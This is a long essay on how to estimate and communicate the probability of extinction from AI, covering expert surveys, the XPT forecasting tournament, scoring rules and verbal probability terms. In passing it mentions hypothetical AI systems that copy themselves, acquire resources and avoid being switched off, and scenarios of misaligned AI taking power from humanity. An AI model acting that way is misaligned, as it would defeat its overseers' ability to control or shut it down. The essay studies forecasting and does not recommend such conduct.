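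Critics mostly accepted this and objected to the headline figure of 1.6 percent. Suppose a town has two kinds of house that look identical. Half have a 1 percent chance of burning down this year, and half have a 49 percent chance. About 25 of every 100 houses will burn down, so someone who doesn't know which kind she lives in faces a 25 percent risk. The geometric mean that Bates used would give her about 9 percent, and she would buy too little insurance. The ordinary mean of the simulations was a little under 10 percent, about six times the headline figure.

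The median can mislead in the same way, because it can be low even when a minority of very dangerous cases makes the overall risk high. If 60 percent of the houses were safe and 40 percent were dangerous, the median house would have a 1 percent risk, but about 20 houses in every 100 would still burn down.

Bates grants that people can argue about which average gives the fairest betting odds, but cares more about the spread. On this view, a funder should try to find out whether the danger is very low or very high, because the two cases call for different plans, just as the householder should find out who did her wiring. But the simulations show that 42 people disagree, not that there are two kinds of world to tell apart. At each step, the method chooses one of those people at random and treats that person as right.

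Bates also admits that the method works badly when the answers to different steps are connected. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe may also think it will be easy to contain, but the simulations can combine her answer to one question with a pessimist's answer to the other. The headline figure depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates left out the outliers at a reader's suggestion, the figure rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent.

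### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these calculations take the structure of the argument for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk assessment gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. To get the probability we actually want, we have to allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

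P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

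Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They divide flaws into three kinds: the general theory may be unsuitable, the model may apply it badly, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. If the theory has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, the model 90 percent and the arithmetic 99 percent, the chance that all three are right is 88 percent.

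The flu dispute has examples of two of these. Fouchier's model assumed that accidents would happen inside his laboratory and that staff would notice them. Lipsitch and Inglesby made an arithmetic mistake. To find the smallest likely death toll of a pandemic, they multiplied seven billion people by a 24 percent infection rate and a 1 percent death rate, but printed the result as 2 million instead of about 17 million. Their *Erratum* (2015) changed the figure to 20 million.

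Applying the formula to Fouchier's estimate raises it greatly. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that his argument is badly wrong, and that in that case Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 0.01 percent is right. The risk is then about one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times his highest figure.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number. If the safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and there is a 1 in a billion chance of disaster if it is, the risk is 1 in a trillion. That is 10²⁸ times Mangano's number, though the collider could still be safe enough to run.

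A second argument can reduce the problem if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A second argument that relies on the same theory or data helps much less.

The formula also has weak inputs, because someone has to guess how likely the argument is to be wrong and how high the risk would be if it were. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these values accurately. But when an estimate is very small, rough guesses are enough to show that the true probability is probably higher, since almost any alternative would raise the estimate.

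Allowing for the chance that the argument is unsound can raise or lower an estimate like Carlsmith's 5 percent. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if his argument is sound, and there is an even chance that it is unsound. If the risk in that case is 1 percent, the overall risk is 3 percent. If the risk in that case is 20 percent, the overall risk is 12.5 percent. A critic who thinks the argument is unsound therefore still has to give their own estimate of the risk.

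## What can be learned from forecasters' track records

A critic of Carlsmith's argument may put the risk at 1 percent while another reader puts it at 20 percent. If they can't settle the argument, they can ask whose past forecasts were more accurate. A forecaster who did well on questions that have since been resolved might deserve more trust on existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT partly to test this idea, asking the same people about events a few years away and about human extinction by 2100. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions.

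### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the question about AI.) The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general, and about 30 of them specialised in AI.

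Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in teams, with superforecasters and experts in separate teams. Next, the organisers combined the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these came to more than five million words.

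The organisers wanted to pay participants for accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For dates after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest earned the best scores. The idea is that if everyone else is working hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same. In an earlier test on forecasts about Covid-19 policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as ordinary scoring did.

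In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers, works for extinction. They point out that the method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. But more effort won't help much if there is little evidence to find, and superforecasters often know each other, so some of them could guess their colleagues' answers from past conversations.

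The results give some support to this second worry. Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates. In the top fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. In the top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts. The lower figures are better if reciprocal scores predict accuracy over eighty years, but nobody has shown that they do.

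The experts weren't a random sample of their professions either. According to comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51 percent of them dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken existential risk seriously. People who already think the danger is high have more reason to spend months on the subject. So the median of 3 percent comes from AI experts who were willing to do this, and others might have given a different number.

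### How far the answers spread

Members of each group also disagreed a great deal, which the medians of 0.38 and 3 percent don't show. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, so an expert near the top of that range thought extinction about 50 times as likely as one near the bottom. Two AI experts gave far lower estimates than the rest, whose estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

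The superforecasters disagreed even more. A quarter of them gave at least 1 percent, some gave zero, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one of the institute's researchers confirms that the superforecasters' lowest answer for extinction by 2030 was zero and their highest first-stage answer was 21.9 percent. A forecaster who answers zero would accept a bet against extinction at any odds. Those who gave zero may only have been rounding down, but then we don't know whether they meant one in a million or one in a trillion.

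These estimates vary so widely that the median is a poor guide to what a typical member of the group thinks. An AI expert picked at random could easily give an answer ten times higher or lower than 3 percent.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Learning something alarming about AI gives a person no obvious reason to worry more about nuclear war. Karger thinks the pattern may come from a general belief about how fragile the world is. If so, each person had formed part of their estimate for AI before they considered any evidence about AI.

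### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Some participants blame the format. They wrote comments to a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalls that feedback often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. He had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and other people's notes often looked hastily written.

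The institute's later project with 22 people makes this explanation less convincing. The participants each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end. Yet the concerned group stayed at about 25 percent and the sceptics at about 0.1 percent. The two groups agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work.

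The organisers also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The best one they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

One candidate question was whether independent testers, such as the research organisation METR, would conclude by 2030 that the leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said that if this happened, they would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, which would still be far below the concerned group's. But they gave it only a 1 percent chance, so on average they expected the question to raise their estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

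Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people search for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when they don't expect to be proved wrong soon. They found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but fairly ordinary short-range ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

That is consistent with confirmation bias, but the first finding also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks the danger will come from systems far more capable than today's should expect the next two years to look fairly normal. She would make the same pattern of forecasts even if she had weighed the evidence perfectly. Her mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, though it doesn't show that she is wrong about AI.

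### What the first results showed

The institute published its first scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI systems later achieved.

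| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four events weren't independent, because a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses. Treating them as independent would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts', which would exaggerate the superforecasters' failure. It is fairer to say that both groups made this mistake and the superforecasters made a bigger one.

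An earlier warning was that the tournament's forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was already wrong when the institute summarised the AI forecasts. The highest amount spent on a run can only rise over time, so somebody must already have spent more than the forecast allowed.

With climate technology, the participants erred in the other direction and were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. No simple correction, such as bringing every technological forecast forward by five years, would have fixed both kinds of error.

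The superforecasters were closer on these two climate questions and the experts were closer on AI. Over all the questions the groups were almost equally accurate, with the most and least accurate only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be chance. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' figure of 0.38 percent because they are better at forecasting in general, or the experts' 3 percent because they know more.

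Both groups did much better than the educated members of the public whom the institute also surveyed. The public's scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So the participants had some skill, at least at forecasting a few years ahead.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, or one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Good scores can therefore be misleading for existential risk. The no-change rule always predicts that humanity will survive, so it will be right every year unless humanity goes extinct.

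The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. A median works well when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't fix a mistake that most of the group shares, and the forecasts about AI suggest that groups like these do share mistakes. For an extinction estimate, a median is probably better than one person's number, but we can't assume the improvement is as large as it was on the 38 questions.

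### What a wrong forecast about AI progress changes

Both groups underestimated AI progress, which is some reason to think they underestimated the risk of extinction too. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is low partly because most of them doubted that very capable AI would arrive soon. In the survey after the tournament, their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2070 was only 13 percent.

When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave median estimates of 1 percent for extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. Someone who trusts them about everything except the speed of AI should therefore raise the 0.38 percent estimate to about 1 percent. If AGI comes decades before 2070, there will be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong, and a figure nearer 3 percent might be reasonable.

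That still leaves a large gap between the superforecasters and someone who says 20 percent. The rest of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, and none of the AI results in the table tests that. A forecaster who was right about an AI system winning a gold medal in mathematics could still be badly wrong about whether people could keep control of a much more capable one.

The next batch of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be a good reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI. If he doesn't, we will learn very little, because both groups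 thought that outcome very likely, at 99 percent for the superforecasters and 91 percent for the experts.

### Accurate forecasters on both sides

The institute also checked whether more accurate participants gave different estimates of existential risk. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' median estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

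This may mean that skill at forecasting the next three years has nothing to do with skill at forecasting extinction. Or 38 questions may be too few to tell the better forecasters from the lucky ones, especially since several of the answers depended on the same surprise about AI. In that case, a connection between the two skills could exist without showing up yet.

The public was an exception, in that people who did better on the short-term questions tended to give lower estimates of existential risk. But many members of the public may have struggled with small probabilities, since their answers fell enormously when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. The result may show only that the same people were careless with both the easy and the hard questions.

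People with good records also disagree outside the tournament. Samotsvety, a forecasting group, has done very well in contests, including one that Scott Alexander ran in 2023. Thirteen of its forecasters put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 2.13 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover needn't kill anyone, but the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of a twelvefold gap.

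Neither critics nor defenders of a 20 percent estimate can therefore settle the matter by citing good forecasters who agree with them. Before the XPT began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that can stand in for the distant ones.

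### Whether a record can reveal exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks, even with plenty of feedback. If that were true, a forecaster could have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of ten thousand about every rare disaster, and extinction estimates would be much harder to defend.

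The argument uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what actually happened. If she gives rain a 20 percent chance and it rains, she scores ln 0.2, or -1.61. If it stays dry, she scores ln 0.8, or -0.22. Scores closer to zero are better, and over many forecasts she does best by stating the probabilities she believes.

Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same, except that she never goes below 1 percent. If the true probability of an event is 0.1 percent, F says 0.1 percent and G says 1 percent. F scores better by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen. G scores better by 2.3 if it does, but it happens only once in a thousand times. On average, F scores better by about 0.007.

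Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, so F and G disagree about only one event in a hundred. Averaged over all events, F's lead falls to about 0.000025 per forecast. Luck on ordinary events moves a single score by about 0.5, or 20,000 times F's lead. If F and G forecast different events, their luck will differ, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it will take roughly a hundred million forecasts for F's lead to show. They left out the constants in the calculation, and including them gives about two billion forecasts each.

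So they are right about the case they describe, and even a little too generous. But it's a strange way to compare two forecasters. In a tournament people usually answer many of the same questions, and the XPT put its questions about extinction to everybody. When F and G forecast the same events, they get identical scores on everything above 1 percent, and the luck on those events cancels out completely. The table shows how much this helps. (Only the general set-up is Narayanan and Kapoor's. The figures are new calculations.)

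| What F and G forecast | Forecasts needed for a 95 percent chance that F scores higher |
|---|---|
| Different events of all probabilities | About 2 billion each |
| The same events of all probabilities | 100,000 to 150,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1 percent | 1,000 to 1,500 |

The choice of scoring rule also matters less than they suggest. They estimate that F and G would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. But roughly 100,000 would be enough on the same events.

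Even a thousand forecasts of rare events is a lot to ask of one person, but we can detect exaggeration with fewer, and without a rival forecaster for comparison. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent probability to each of 300 independent events. If she is right, about three of them should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. If none of them happens, we have reason to doubt her estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the same rule to laboratory infections.

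Narayanan and Kapoor ask us to compare someone who says 1 percent with someone who says one in a million. If they had given these probabilities to each of the 300 events and none happened, that would favour the lower figure by about 20 to 1. A single occurrence among the 300 would favour the higher figure by about 500 to 1. We could therefore learn a great deal from a few hundred suitable events about which of them to believe.

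The test becomes impractical for smaller probabilities. Checking a forecaster who always says 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 events, and checking one who always says 1 in a million takes about three million. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 1 in a million, and nobody could make enough forecasts in a lifetime to show whether they can tell that probability from 1 in 10 million.

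Larger probabilities are easy to check. If a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance to each of 14 independent events, and her forecasts are right, there is less than a 5 percent chance that none of them will happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent is giving a probability of this size, not a tiny one, and we could check fairly quickly whether other events she calls 20 percent likely happen about a fifth of the time.

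### A reason to aim high

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the scoring rule encourages exaggeration. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, and no later success can make up for it. They argue that if she isn't sure of the right probability, she will protect herself by choosing a number near the top of her range.

She does have a reason to avoid zero, but her best answer under the logarithmic rule is the average of her range, not the top. Suppose she thinks the true chance of some disaster is equally likely to be 2 percent or practically nothing. Her best answer is then 1 percent. That may look inflated to someone who thinks the chance is practically nothing, but it is also the number she should use to decide how much insurance to buy, as in the town with two kinds of house.

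Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the rule requires the average, though they suspect the median is closer to what most people mean by their "true belief".

### Finding events that are similar enough

The main obstacle is finding events similar enough to extinction from AI to test forecasters on. Karger says that most research on good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability is between 20 and 80 percent. Researchers could collect 300 unlikely events from other fields, such as coups in stable countries or failures of large dams. A forecaster who did well on them would show that she can handle small probabilities, but not that she knows anything about AI.

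The events also have to be independent. If a sample consisted of three hundred questions about whether AI systems will pass certain tests, one unexpected advance could decide most of them at once, as one may have decided the four AI results in the XPT. We would then learn little more from them than from a handful of independent questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of AI milestones are worth making, because a forecaster who has predicted earlier milestones well will probably predict later ones well. Track records can therefore help, to a limited extent, with estimates of extinction risk. The first two steps in Carlsmith's chain are whether people can build very capable AI systems that plan, and whether they have strong incentives to do so. Forecasters can build a relevant record on both steps within a few years, and a reader could reasonably replace Carlsmith's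 65 and 80 percent with the estimates of the forecaster who does best.

Forecasters are harder to test on the later steps. For the fourth, in which AI systems do more than $1 trillion of damage, they might be scored on some questions about smaller accidents and failed attempts to control AI systems. For the fifth, in which nearly all of humanity permanently loses power, there is nothing to score. Carlsmith gave that step 40 percent, and we can't use any forecaster's record to judge whether 1 percent would be closer.

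## Whether to give a number, a range, words or nothing

Suppose a reporter asks an AI researcher how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The researcher knows that nobody can score most of the judgements behind her answer. She could say "3 percent", "somewhere between 0.1 and 20 percent", or "unlikely, but I worry about it". She could also refuse to say how likely it is and instead explain how she thinks it might happen.

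### The case for a number

Scott Alexander regards "unlikely" as a vaguer kind of percentage, so he would give the number. On Astral Codex Ten, he uses the example of people reaching Pluto or the Andromeda Galaxy by 2050, both of which are "very unlikely". Someone might get to Pluto with enough luck, but getting to Andromeda would require new physics. A speaker needs an extra phrase to express that difference in words, and then more phrases for the cases in between. With "likely" and "unlikely" she has two options, with "very" and "somewhat" added she has four, and with whole percentages she has about a hundred.

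As with his two coins, he denies that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. He would give 0.001 percent both to the claim that vaccines cause autism and to the claim that drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of good studies contradict the first and nobody has ever proposed the second. He replies that listeners can ask about the evidence. That works well in conversation, but less well once newspapers have copied the number, because their readers can't question the forecaster. Evan Hubinger's 10 percent lost its original time limit when newspapers copied it.

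Alexander's most ambitious argument is that good forecasters' numbers behave like probabilities. Suppose the forecasting group Samotsvety gives a president a 17 percent chance of being impeached. Events that the group rates at 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time. Other good forecasters would probably reach a similar figure, and the figure rises when the news makes impeachment more likely. An oil trader who used the group's figures would do better in the long run than one who always added 5 percentage points to them. If someone still objects to calling such a number a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

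Forecasts of extinction lack most of these properties, since nobody can score them and good forecasters disagree widely. So Alexander's argument about words applies to extinction much better than his argument about chances. When the researcher says 3 percent, she tells the reporter clearly what she believes, but she doesn't show that her number has the same properties as Samotsvety's 17 percent.

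Alexander also answers people who complain that a probability isn't an argument. He compares quoting the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent with saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither statement is an argument, but each is evidence that arguments exist and have convinced someone who knows the field. The comparison makes the 20 percent seem more widely accepted than it is, though, because climatologists largely agree about global warming, while AI experts disagree enormously about extinction. The number you quote therefore depends heavily on which expert you choose.

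### How much accuracy rounding loses

*The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the extra detail in a number is worth having. It used 764,448 forecasts that 1,718 people made between 2011 and 2013 for the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The 288 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a particular date.

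The researchers took numerical forecasts, divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into a few categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and measured how much accuracy fell. They used the Brier score, a squared error, so lower is better. For example, if an event has a 60 percent chance and a forecaster says 60 percent, her average score is 0.24. With only two categories, her 60 percent becomes 75 percent and her average score rises to 0.26, about 9 percent worse.

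The table shows the average loss over all the questions. (The middle two columns apply the method to two sample forecasts, with categories of equal width.)

| Categories | What an intelligence analyst might write | 60% becomes | 2% becomes | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that…" | 75% | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 50% | 17% | More than 10% |
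| 7 | Terms from "remote" to "almost certain" | 64% | 7% | Roughly 1 to 2% |

Superforecasters lost far more. Their scores became over 500 percent worse when their forecasts were rounded to two categories, because their original errors were so small. A forecast of 2 percent for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it up to 25 percent raises that to 0.0625. Numeracy and education made little difference to how much people gained from precision once the researchers allowed for skill, effort and practice. People randomly assigned to an hour of training made better use of fine distinctions.

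The study is good evidence that the numbers in political forecasts carry information, but weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction. The average forecast was made 72 days before the answer was known, and the researchers counted anything over 83 days as long-term. Rounding reduced accuracy less for those long-term forecasts, which suggests that precision becomes less useful as the date gets further away.

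The results for low probabilities make a figure like 0.38 percent harder to defend. In 2015 US intelligence narrowed its lowest category, "remote", to between 1 and 5 percent. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the lowest forecasts to the middle of that category, accuracy didn't fall, and many forecasts improved because the forecasters had been too confident. The XPT's medians for extinction from AI, 0.38 and 3 percent, would both have gone into this category. The Brier score is also a poor test of such differences. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of one in a million scores only 0.0001 better than a forecast of 1 percent. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell 0.38 percent from 3 percent.

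### Numbers that come from ignorance

Alexander claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. He reasons from an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has divided into two groups, "heads" and "tails", without telling you which outcomes are in which group. In that case 50 percent is right, because you would know just as little if the labels were swapped.

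The Rebus Community textbook *Epistemology, Probability, and Science* uses a similar example, whether the number of people alive is odd or even, where the probability of each is 50 percent. If the question is instead whether that number ends in a 7, you know just as little and there are still two answers, yes and no, but the probability should be 10 percent. The 50 percent came from odd and even being symmetrical outcomes.

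We have no rule for dividing up the possible outcomes of AI. If we know nothing and treat the outcomes as equally likely, then with two outcomes, that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, the chance of extinction is 50 percent. If we add a third, in which AI takes control but leaves people alive, the chance falls to 33 percent. And if we use ignorance to justify a 50 percent chance of extinction by 2050 and also a 50 percent chance by 2100, we imply that there is no chance of it happening between those dates, which ignorance can't justify.

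Some models of AI risk have several layers of protection, and a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail. With four layers and a 50 percent chance that each fails, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. But the model has five possible outcomes, since any of the four layers could be the first to hold, or none might. Treating those outcomes as equally likely gives a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that indifference in a model of this kind gives a higher probability of catastrophe than it first seems to, because of how the layers are related.

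Alexander could drop the 50 percent without weakening his case much. He expects most people to reject it because, he says, they aren't really ignorant. They know that most technologies haven't destroyed the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. That sort of knowledge determines a person's estimate.

titotal's Ed, with his 5 percent for Yellowstone, made a different mistake. He assumed that if he knew little about an event, its probability had to be at least 5 percent. As titotal points out, anyone who follows this rule will greatly overestimate rare events. You can't say exactly how likely Vladimir Putin is to die next year by slipping on a banana peel, but you can be very sure that he won't.

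Ed's answer was about 700 times the scientific figure of 1 in 14,000. Without realizing it, he already knew enough to doubt his answer. A 5 percent chance every fifty years would mean an eruption about once every thousand years, and he would probably have heard of the last one.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises a subtler version of Ed's rule. Some people argue that a claim about the far future isn't impossible, give it a 1 percent chance, and then point out that even 1 percent matters when the stakes are enormous. Thorstad objects that the 1 percent needs evidence of its own. It isn't impossible that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, but he would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are also too many such claims for each to get 1 percent. If each of a thousand predictions rules out all the others, at most one can be true, so their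 probabilities can't average more than 0.1 percent.

The philosophical norm of regularity forbids giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to something that could be either true or false. In *Humble Epistemology*, De Canson says there are many arguments against it, and defends a weaker principle. But even regularity wouldn't justify going from "not impossible" to 1 percent, since it would also allow a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

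Thorstad mainly criticizes the detailed prediction that existential risk is high now but will soon fall by a factor of at least ten thousand and stay low for perhaps a million years. The claim that AI will cause extinction by 2100 is much less specific, because it covers every way that could happen, and people have given reasons for believing it. So his criticism doesn't show that the probability is tiny, but it does mean that "you can't rule it out" isn't a reason to say 1 percent, just as "probably not" isn't a reason to say zero.

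### The case for a range

Imprecise probability represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For a coin she knows to be fair, her set for heads contains only 50 percent. For a coin that might be biased either way, it might contain everything from 10 to 90 percent. So a range can show a difference between the coins that is lost if she says "50 percent" for both.

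That difference matters when someone uses a forecast to answer a further question. Suppose two people each put the chance of nuclear war next year at 1 percent. One is sure that the risk is 1 percent every year, which gives a 63 percent chance of war within a century. The other thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or zero. That averages to 1 percent for next year but gives only 43 percent for the century, because if the risk is zero it stays zero. This is why *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* recommends a different kind of model for extrapolating forecasts. Alexander could fairly answer that a listener who cares about the century should ask for a forecast about the century, but the listener would have to know to ask for one.

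The second forecaster in this example doesn't strictly have an imprecise probability. She can say how likely each yearly risk is, so she can average them into a single number. Someone with an imprecise probability of 1 to 20 percent declines to say which numbers in the range deserve more weight.

Choosing the ends of the range is difficult. A person who couldn't settle on one number now has to settle on two, and it's hard to explain why the range starts at 1 percent and not at 0.5. GiveWell can give a range for how long a net lasts, and someone could measure nets to check it. Nobody can check a range for the probability of extinction that way. The researcher could tell the reporter "0 to 100 percent", which must include the true value but gives no information about it.

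New evidence may not narrow the range much. Suppose the researcher starts at 1 to 20 percent and then learns something five times as likely if AI is heading for a catastrophe as if it isn't. Applying Bayes' rule to both ends gives about 5 to 56 percent. The odds at the top are still about 25 times the odds at the bottom. Evidence narrows a range of this kind only when the probabilities in the set come with different expectations about what we will observe.

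A range is also hard to act on. A precaution that costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 5 percent, so a range of 1 to 20 percent doesn't settle whether to buy it. The buyer could be cautious and use 20 percent, but then the rest of the range has no effect on her decision. If she uses a figure from the middle instead, she is relying on a single number again.

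Caution can also cost her money. Suppose she gives some event a range of 10 to 80 percent, and someone offers her two bets, one after the other:

- The first bet pays her $15 if the event happens and costs her $10 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking at any probability above 40 percent.
- The second bet pays her $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs her $10 if it does, so it is worth taking at any probability below 60 percent.

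She is certain to gain $5 if she takes both bets, but she turns both down if she judges each by the least favourable probability in her range. Anyone with a single probability would have taken at least one. She can avoid the mistake if she knows both bets are coming and considers them together, but people usually don't know in advance which decisions to consider together.

### What a reader learns from words

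Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Friedman and colleagues recount that Kennedy took this as encouragement. The general who wrote the phrase later said he had meant something closer to "not too good".

Words can hide disagreements inside a group as well. In 2011 the CIA told President Obama that there was a "strong possibility" that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. When Obama pressed for details, the agency's deputy director said 60 percent and another official said 95 percent. Obama asked why they differed. The deputy director explained that the agency's mistake about Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. That was worth knowing, and "strong possibility" had concealed it. (Obama wasn't entirely won over by the numbers, and wondered whether they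 disguised the uncertainty.)

People who prefer words say that numbers suggest a scientific rigour the analysis doesn't have. Words also make it easier for a committee to agree on a text, which matters when time is short, although the committee may be agreeing only on the wording. It is also hard to hold anyone to a vague forecast. Researchers who examined 2,897 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found a third too vague to score.

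Suppose an AI company rates the risk that one of its models does serious harm as "very low", and rates the risk from its next model as "low". A reader can tell that the company is more worried, or wants to sound more careful, but not whether the risk rose from one in a million to one in 10,000 or from 2 percent to 4 percent. The company might even have kept the same best guess and chosen the higher category because its tests had become less reliable. The reader could rule out some of these possibilities if the company had published what each term means and why the rating changed.

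Definitions help only if the categories suit the subject. On a scale with five equal categories, "remote" covers everything from 0 to 20 percent, so an expert who puts the chance of extinction at 19 percent and a superforecaster who puts it at one in a million would use the same word. A scale for extinction would need most of its categories below 5 percent, each perhaps covering a factor of ten. It would also need to make clear whether the words describe the likelihood or the strength of the evidence, which are often confused in intelligence reports. Friedman and colleagues warn that even then, readers may ignore the definitions and go by what the words normally mean to them.

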